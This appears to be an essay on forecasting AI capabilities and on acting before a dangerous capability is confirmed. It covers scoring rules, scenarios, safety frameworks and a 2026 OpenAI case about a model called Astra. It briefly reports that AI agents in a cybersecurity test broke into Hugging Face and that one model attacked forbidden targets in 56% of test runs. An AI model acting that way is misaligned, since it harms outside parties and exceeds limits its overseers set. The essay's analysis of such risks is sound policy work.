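The vaguest way to express uncertainty is to say that a capability cannot be ruled out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes several developers who added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That wording is as consistent with a 1% chance as with a 60% chance. Testing can reduce this uncertainty but rarely removes it. A model that fails 30 independent attempts at a task could still have a success rate of nearly 10%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about one time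 in 20. Better prompting might also raise the rate.

### Four sources of doubt

Suppose the longest 50% time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. Growing from 40 to 2,000 hours takes about 5.6 doublings.

A forecaster may be unsure of a parameter. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives dates from April 2028 to February 2029. Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, though the data are consistent with anything from 2 to 6 times. Over four years, that range becomes 16 to about 1,300 times. For growth at the top of the range, the report itself gives only 10 to 100 times by 2030, which fits two- or threefold annual growth better than sixfold.

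A forecaster may also doubt the formula itself, which is called model uncertainty. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, show how much depends on the shape of the curve. In their fastest scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks by 2030, and each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if the reduction were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 if the doubling time were constant. They call the choice of 10% "relatively arbitrary". Past data can hardly settle it, because if the first doubling takes seven months, a 3% reduction makes the second only about six days shorter, far too little to detect in METR's measurements.

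Measurement adds further uncertainty, which a narrow interval around a date usually leaves out. Costa treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompting method, a computing budget and a judge, so the score can change while the model stays the same. He also compared six models' results on MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores on the two tests rose at almost the same rate on one mathematical scale, but on another, scores on MMLU-Pro rose about twice as fast.

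Human choices are different because people have not made them yet. If the forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching 2,000 hours by some date without a deliberate slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 30% chance to the slowdown itself, her overall forecast is

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$$

Someone who reports only the 60% should say that the forecast is conditional. The forecast may also affect the choice, since an alarming one could make a slowdown more likely.

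### Three forecasts from the same data

METR's three trend lines from January 2026 came from one set of results and differed only in their starting year. Extended from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, they reach 2,000 hours in January 2028 (doubling every 88.6 days), September 2028 (130.8 days) or September 2029 (196.5 days). A fourth possibility is that the horizon levels off at 80 hours and never reaches 2,000. The 80-hour limit follows Hobbs and colleagues' rule for stalled progress, which sets the limit at twice the current level.

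Three forecasters accept all of these figures but give them different weights:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 88.6 days | 55% | 25% | 5% |
| Doubling every 130.8 days | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Plateau | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Median date | January 2028 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| Date by which the chance reaches 90% | September 2029 | Never | Never |
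| Chance by the end of 2028 | 80% | 65% | 30% |

The medians are 20 months apart, though nobody disputes a single measurement. The tails are even more sensitive. If B moved 10 percentage points from the plateau to the slowest line, the median would still be September 2028, but the 90% date would change from "never" to September 2029. (Allowing for error within each line would turn these jumps into gradual changes.)

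Averages can mislead when the possibilities are so far apart. At the end of 2028, the horizon would be about 31,000 hours on the fastest line, 3,600 on the middle one, 800 on the slowest and 80 on the plateau. B's median is 3,600 hours, but its mean is about 9,300, mostly because of the fastest line, which has only a quarter of the weight.

Six months of new data would settle part of the disagreement. By then, the fastest line reaches 166 hours and the slowest reaches 76. But 76 hours is too close to the plateau's 80 to tell slow progress from none, which would take closer to a year of data.

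### Scoring a probability

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. The two most common rules are the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, and the logarithmic score:

$$\text{logarithmic score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

Lower scores are better on both. The table shows the three forecasters' scores on whether the horizon reaches 2,000 hours by the end of 2028, along with those of a fourth forecaster who is almost certain that it will.

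| Chance given | Brier if it happens | Log if it happens | Brier if not | Log if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 80% (A) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 65% (B) | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 30% (C) | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

If A raised the forecast from 80% to 99%, the logarithmic score would improve by 0.21 if the event happened and worsen by 3.00 if it didn't. The change would improve A's expected score only if the real chance were above 93%. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty under this score if it happens.

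Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. A person who believes the chance is 70% expects a logarithmic score, where lower is better, of 0.61 for saying 70%, 0.69 for saying 50% and 0.76 for saying 90%.

Two bad forecasts can have similar Brier scores but very different logarithmic scores. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Because it happened, their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, and their logarithmic scores are 3.77 and 2.45. The logarithmic scores are further apart because the superforecasters gave the event just over a quarter of the probability that the experts did.

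The logarithmic rule also works for ranges. Suppose a benchmark has 100 possible scores. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over all of them gets a penalty of 4.61 whatever the result. If she instead puts 95% on ten neighbouring scores and spreads the rest evenly, her penalty is 2.35 when the result falls inside her range and 7.50 when it falls outside. Raising the 95% to 99.9% would improve the first figure only to 2.30 but worsen the second to 11.41. A forecaster who knows something therefore gains much more from narrowing her range than from claiming to be nearly certain of it.

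Costa wants forecasters to commit to a method in advance and use proper scoring rules to test it on past data, including data from periods when a benchmark changed. This would test whether their ranges were wide enough to cover changes in measurement, but not whether they had given the right weight to a plateau that has never happened.

### One distribution or several futures

Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" when people cannot agree on which model describes a situation or how likely its outcomes are. Forecasters A, B and C disagree in this way. They could combine their views into one distribution, and a simple average would give a 58% chance by the end of 2028. They could also report the range from 30% to 80%, or describe the four futures without any probabilities.

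The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes the last approach for AI in 2030. It presents the four scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely. By 2030, AI systems might still need a lot of human help with tasks that take people hours, or they might match people at nearly all cognitive work. The report advises governments to plan for several scenarios, since they could otherwise underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances with little practical use.

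The best argument against a single number is that it can conceal how much people know. Someone might give 50% to a coin toss, and also to an AI milestone because one model gives it 90%, another gives it 10%, and she trusts them equally. The two forecasts look identical. But they would respond to evidence very differently. Suppose each model gives a second, similar milestone the same chance as the first. If the first milestone happens, her trust in the optimistic model rises to 90%, and her forecast for the second becomes

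$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 82\%$$

After one coin toss, the chance of heads on the next is still 50%. So a probability distribution can express this kind of doubt if it covers several events together and the forecaster publishes the weights. The objection applies only to a single 50% forecast, not to probabilities in general.

The complaint that nobody knows the right weights is harder to answer. Hobbs and colleagues declined to assign any because they thought the uncertainty was too great. But the experts they consulted did not consider the four scenarios equally likely. They expected systems in 2030 to resemble those in the scenarios of slower or continued progress, although they all thought a wide range was possible. In the safety report, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would happen in two years in the near future, while superforecasters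 gave 8%. These figures differ by a factor of 2.5, but they are still more informative than the word "plausible".

When scenarios have no probabilities attached, readers may treat them as equally likely. Progress falls below the trend in two of the OECD paper's four scenarios, but in only one of the three trajectories in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Such readers would put the chance of slower progress at one half based on the OECD paper, but at one third based on the British one.

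The way researchers select scenarios makes such counting even less reliable. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, uses scenarios to test policies. Its researchers began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast and whether governments agree on a binding safety treaty. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into ten stories and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

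CFG decided against giving its scenarios probabilities, to keep readers' attention on the decisions that could lead to each one. But discarding implausible combinations already requires a rough judgement of probability, which is harder to check without numbers. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That is a reasonable way to choose tests for a policy, but it makes the set unsuitable as a forecast. The published sets also aren't fully independent, because CFG's experts included Hobbs and Docherty, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*.

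Scenarios can be wrong if they include numbers, although people who prefer probabilities often object that they can't be. Hobbs and colleagues gave each of their four scenarios a rule for how task length would grow. Applied to METR's newer estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, the rules give horizons of about 7, 12, 13 and 14 hours for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was about 40 hours. Hobbs and colleagues meant the rules only as illustrations, METR has since changed its tasks, and the scenarios for 2030 could still cover the eventual result. Even so, all four scenarios started too slowly on this measure, although they were chosen to show the range of possibilities. They had no probabilities attached, so nobody can say how much this should surprise Hobbs and colleagues.

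A forecaster who gives a wide range of probabilities, such as "between 5% and 95%", can hardly be wrong but tells readers very little. For a measurable quantity on a stated date, a distribution with published weights is better, because others can score it and change the weights they dispute. Scenarios are more useful for finding outcomes that everyone has forgotten to give any weight. Andrew Ng's 2016 table, for example, omitted programming.

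### The forecasts compared

The table gives the main forecasts whose results are known or partly known, with some that are not due.

| Quantity forecast | Distance ahead | Stated range | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's success on programming problems | 1,000 times the compute of the models used | None | Close, but too high for the easiest problems |
| 50% horizon in September 2026, from METR's trend since 2023 | About 9 months | Doubling every 107 to 161 days, or 18 to 34 hours | About 40 hours, on different tasks |
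| Claude Mythos Preview's horizon: 87 hours | None, the model existed | None | METR's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Best MATH score in June 2022: 12.7% | 10 months | 90% interval, well below the result | 50.3% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 3 years | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
| SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025: 88% | 1 year | 80% intervals, of which 87% held the result | 80.9% |
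| AI companies' revenue in 2025: $16 billion | 1 year | 80% intervals, of which 58% held the result | $30.4 billion |
| 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 8 months | Group medians from 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Human-level machines (HLMI): 2047 | 24 years | Typical answers of 10% within 5 years, 90% within 50 | Not due |
| Affordable compute for transformative AI: 2052 | 32 years | 10% by 2031, almost 80% by 2100 | Not due, but effective compute grew about three times as fast per year as forecast |
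| Events of 2025 in *AI 2027* | 9 months | None for the story | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| Length of software tasks in 2030, in the OECD paper | Over 4 years | 4 hours to more than a month, without probabilities | Above all four paths in September 2026 |
| 50 to 100 years of biology, compressed | After powerful AI arrives | 5 to 10 years | Not started |

Most of the errors were underestimates of progress. They include the forecasts for MATH, the Olympiad, revenue and algorithmic efficiency, and probably those for the horizon at the end of 2026 and for mathematical research in the AI Impacts survey. Forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, in the first year of *AI 2027*, on GPT-4's easiest problems and probably for Mythos Preview. Two of these four overestimates came from people who expected progress to speed up or treated a single jump as a new trend. On benchmarks, the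 underestimates were also larger than the overestimates.

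## Acting before a capability is confirmed

Developers and governments often have to decide how to respond to a dangerous capability when forecasts and early tests leave it unclear whether the capability exists. They may act too late if they wait for confirmation, or adopt unnecessary safeguards if they act on a suspicion. OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it had built but not yet released.

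### The Astra decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. Its highest level for cyberattacks is Critical, one step above High. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

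On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without publishing any scores.

OpenAI already had reason to worry about what its models might do inside the company. In July, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

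| Date | What OpenAI knew about Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Early tests were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical | Paused work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and monitored all its work as an agent |
| 18 August | The evidence was still preliminary | Kept many tasks paused and its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | New security requirements were in place for the large run | Restarted that run |
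| 1 September | Astra had produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Named Astra Critical and limited access to its advanced cybersecurity functions |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the September decision. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks that exploit known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of the browser's protected area and took full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

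Interpreting even this evidence required some judgement, because the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described successful attacks on only a few. A developer that waited for certainty could have gone on testing for much longer.

Waiting until 1 September would have delayed OpenAI's 7 August measures by 25 days. This would have made little difference to the public, because OpenAI did not release Astra during that time. Inside the company, however, a model that turned out to be Critical would have kept working in environments that OpenAI considered too weakly protected. Some of the protection would have existed anyway, because the company was already tightening security after the Hugging Face break-in.

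Nobody can know whether Astra would have done any harm in those 25 days. In a test modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This suggests that Astra was the safer model, but OpenAI did not publish the result until September. Gathering proof is also risky, because testers can only show that a model can attack well-protected systems by letting it try. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test.

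OpenAI wrote that the precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. When it released Astra in early September, it opened the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

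### Europe's duty to forecast

OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra only after testing the model. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to looking further ahead by defining risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. The code describes how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act.

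For each risk with such tiers, developers must also publish in their safety framework, or at least give the EU's AI Office, estimates of when they reasonably foresee having a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by their existing models. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and developers may use surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies. They must justify the estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

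Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations apply to developers whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes the company's framework under the Code. Its third and highest tier for cyberattacks has the same definition as Critical. OpenAI had first treated a model as High that February, and Astra reached Critical seven months later. If OpenAI had estimated in February that reaching Critical would take two to four years, a plan based on that estimate would have left too little time to strengthen security.

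Other duties in the Code make such an estimate more useful. Signatories promise to make their best efforts to gather information for it after a model goes on sale. They also tell the AI Office how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. If they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act before going further.

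A signatory could still satisfy the wording with a range so wide that the AI Office would learn almost nothing from it, and signatories do not have to score their estimates afterwards. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting worried that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments in frontier AI, and they recommended a special unit for this. Without one, the office would find it hard to tell whether a signatory had estimated carefully or picked a range that suited it.

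### Margins and promises

Most company policies are based on if-then commitments, in which the company commits to applying stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies. METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the first version of its comparison.

A commitment of this kind can fail if tests understate what a model can do, or if the model improves after the last test. Companies can allow for this with a safety margin, which means acting some distance below the dangerous level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80. Poor elicitation may hide 10 points, models gain 3 points a month, and the company tests every two months. It should act at

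$$80 - 10 - (2 \times 3) = 64$$

If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the company should act when a model scores 58. A margin that was wide enough last year may be too narrow now, which is one reason to measure acceleration like the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. A wider margin also causes more false alarms, because some models that score 58 will never reach 80.

Signatories of the European Code must include a safety margin and consider weak elicitation, later improvements, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar past assessments when setting it. A company whose earlier estimates were usually too low should therefore set a larger margin. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had.

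Anthropic uses fewer fixed thresholds than before. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. The company instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control. Such an argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

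Anthropic still has a threshold for automated AI research that a forecast can trigger. The threshold can be met before progress doubles if the company expects it to double and AI could plausibly explain much of the increase.

Under Anthropic's old policy, as Semafor describes it, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

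Anthropic now promises to delay a model only if the model crosses the threshold for automated research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To apply this rule, the company has to forecast what its rivals' unreleased models can do, and outside estimates of such models are often poor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

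GovAI, an AI governance research group, stresses in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards. The company also began publishing regular reports on its models' overall risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. OpenAI had reserved a similar option a year earlier. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

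Outside reviewers rate these policies poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that vague commitments make it hard to predict what companies will do or tell whether they have kept their promises. The median company scored about 18%, and a company that adopted every rival's best practices would score 54%.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how likely a danger has to be before a precaution makes sense. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a share *e* of a loss *L*. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves *peL* on average, so it is worth taking when

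$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent half of a $2 billion loss. It is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 2%. At exactly 2%, the precaution would be unnecessary 49 times out of 50 and still break even on average. A developer that waited until the loss was more likely than not would therefore wait far too long.

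Delay also deprives people of benefits. If these are worth *B*, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C + B}{eL}$$

If customers lose $30 million because they get the model late, the required probability rises from 2% to 5%. *B* includes only the benefits that people lose. Someone who gets a useful program a month late and then uses it for years loses about a month's benefit.

Companies may weigh the danger differently from everyone else. If the developer would bear only $200 million of the loss, it would have reason to act only once the probability reached 50%, although the public would want it to act at 5%. This gap is a reason for governments to set some of the rules, even when they and the company agree on the probability.

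Waiting can be worthwhile if a test is due next month. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a year of safeguards would cost $50 million, with $10 million spent in the first month and $40 million over the rest of the year. The test will show for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it is, a fifth of the avoidable loss would occur before the result arrives.

| Choice | Average loss averted | Average cost | Net benefit |
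|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use safeguards all year | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Wait for the test, then act if necessary | $80 million | $4 million | $76 million |
| Use safeguards now, continue only if the test shows danger | $100 million | $14 million | $86 million |

Temporary safeguards are the best choice here because they protect people during the month of waiting and then usually end. If only a twentieth of the loss could occur in that month, waiting would be better, with a net benefit of $91 million. OpenAI did something similar to the temporary option in August, when it restricted its riskiest work with Astra while it gathered evidence, but the evidence confirmed the danger and many of the controls stayed.

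The test does not have to be perfect. Even if it misses a fifth of dangerous models, a reassuring result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%. Safeguards for the rest of the year would cost $40 million and could avert $800 million in harm, so they would be worth keeping only if the probability of danger were above 5%.

### The case for acting early

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting on weak evidence may lead them to adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst when capabilities arrive faster than safeguards, because work on a safeguard that takes six months to build has to start six months before anyone needs it.

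This work can take weeks. OpenAI began strengthening its research systems after the break-in in July, and in mid-August many tasks with Astra were still waiting to move to better-protected systems. If OpenAI had started only after confirming that Astra was Critical, it would have had to choose between a longer delay and weaker protection.

An overly cautious decision is also often easier to reverse than an overconfident one. OpenAI could restart its large training run within weeks, but a company cannot take back a model once thieves have copied it. Past forecasts of benchmark progress were more often too low than too high, so people who wait for a capability's forecast date may have less time than they expect.

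### Victims, invented numbers and rivals

Critics can reply that precaution also harms people. A hospital's security team may need the same functions that OpenAI withheld from attackers, and criminals may find a flaw in the hospital's systems while the team waits for access. Delay could do even more harm in medicine if Amodei's hopeful forecast is right. If a treatment would save 120,000 lives a year, delaying it by a month would lead to about 10,000 deaths, and the people who died would probably never know that an earlier release could have saved them.

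This is a good argument against broad or open-ended delays, but a weaker one against narrow delays. OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions but released the rest of the model, and planned to give defenders wider access in stages. The European Code likewise encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical research. Restrictions this precise are difficult to achieve, as the interruptions to legitimate work show, but they lower *B* while keeping most of the protection.

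Another objection is that people can justify almost anything by inventing probabilities and losses. The $50 million precaution is justified only if a $2 billion loss has a probability of at least 5%. If someone raises the loss to $2 trillion, a probability of one in 20,000 is enough, and nobody can reliably distinguish that from one in 2 million for something that has never happened. People can abuse the vague phrase "cannot rule out" in the same way.

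Opponents of a precaution can do the same by imagining enormous benefits, so the formula can't settle a dispute when every number in it is a guess. It is more useful when there is evidence about the probability, such as OpenAI's tests. It can also show when a disagreement doesn't matter. The experts and superforecasters in the International AI Safety Report put the chance of a sudden jump in progress at 20% and 8% respectively. Both groups should support a precaution against it that is worth taking if the chance is above 5%, but they would disagree about one that is worth taking only if the chance is above 10%.

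The hardest objection to answer is that another company may offer the same dangerous functions without safeguards, so attackers could use its model instead. In the earlier example, the precaution might then avert only 5% of the loss instead of 50%, which would raise the probability required to justify it from 5% to 50%. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

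The argument applies less to harm that a developer's own models could do during training or testing. It is just as useful for OpenAI to stop its agents from breaking out of a test even if a rival is careless. The argument can also become self-fulfilling, because if every company will pause only when the others do, none has a reason to go first. A rule that binds all of them would solve this problem, and an agreement they could verify might too.

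Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about who should slow down and under what conditions. OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and in September that developers need to be willing to slow down when protections are insufficient. Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, though Semafor had reported earlier that he and the head of Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could do so without regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes companies' promises as having "weak teeth" and urges Anthropic to reverse part of its February change.

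Another argument against slowing down is that a long delay could leave software exposed if attackers get comparable models elsewhere. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. This argument supports giving defenders early access more than releasing the models to everyone immediately. It also depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws the models find.

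### Preparing for benefits at either speed

Uncertainty about when a capability will arrive also affects preparations for good outcomes. Suppose a health ministry has $100 million to spend and doesn't know whether AI will soon produce many promising drugs. It can expand hospitals' capacity to run clinical trials, or build laboratories that are useful only if those drugs arrive soon. The values below are invented.

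| Choice | Value if progress is fast | Value if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expand clinical trials | $500 million | $120 million |
| Build special laboratories | $900 million | $0 |

Expanding trials is better than keeping the money whether AI progress is fast or slow, because hospitals can also use the extra capacity to test drugs that people designed. The ministry can therefore choose between those two options without settling any dispute about AI. Choosing between trials and laboratories depends on a forecast, because the laboratories have a higher average value only if the chance of fast progress is above 23%. If the laboratories don't take long to build, the ministry could expand trials now and decide whether to build the laboratories when the first drugs look promising.

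Fixing software vulnerabilities is another preparation that helps whether AI progress is fast or slow. It protects people from human criminals in either case, and if progress is fast, it also protects them from much stronger attackers and makes it safer to release useful models widely. Training more people to test AI systems also helps in both cases, since regulators and hospitals will need them even if models improve only a little.

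Plans that depend on a single date are more fragile. If a country stopped training doctors because it expected AI to replace them by 2030, it would need many years to recover if the forecast were wrong. If it instead expected no important changes before 2050, effective new drugs might wait years for a place in a trial. It would be safer to keep training doctors while expanding trials, and to agree in advance which results would justify moving more money between the two.
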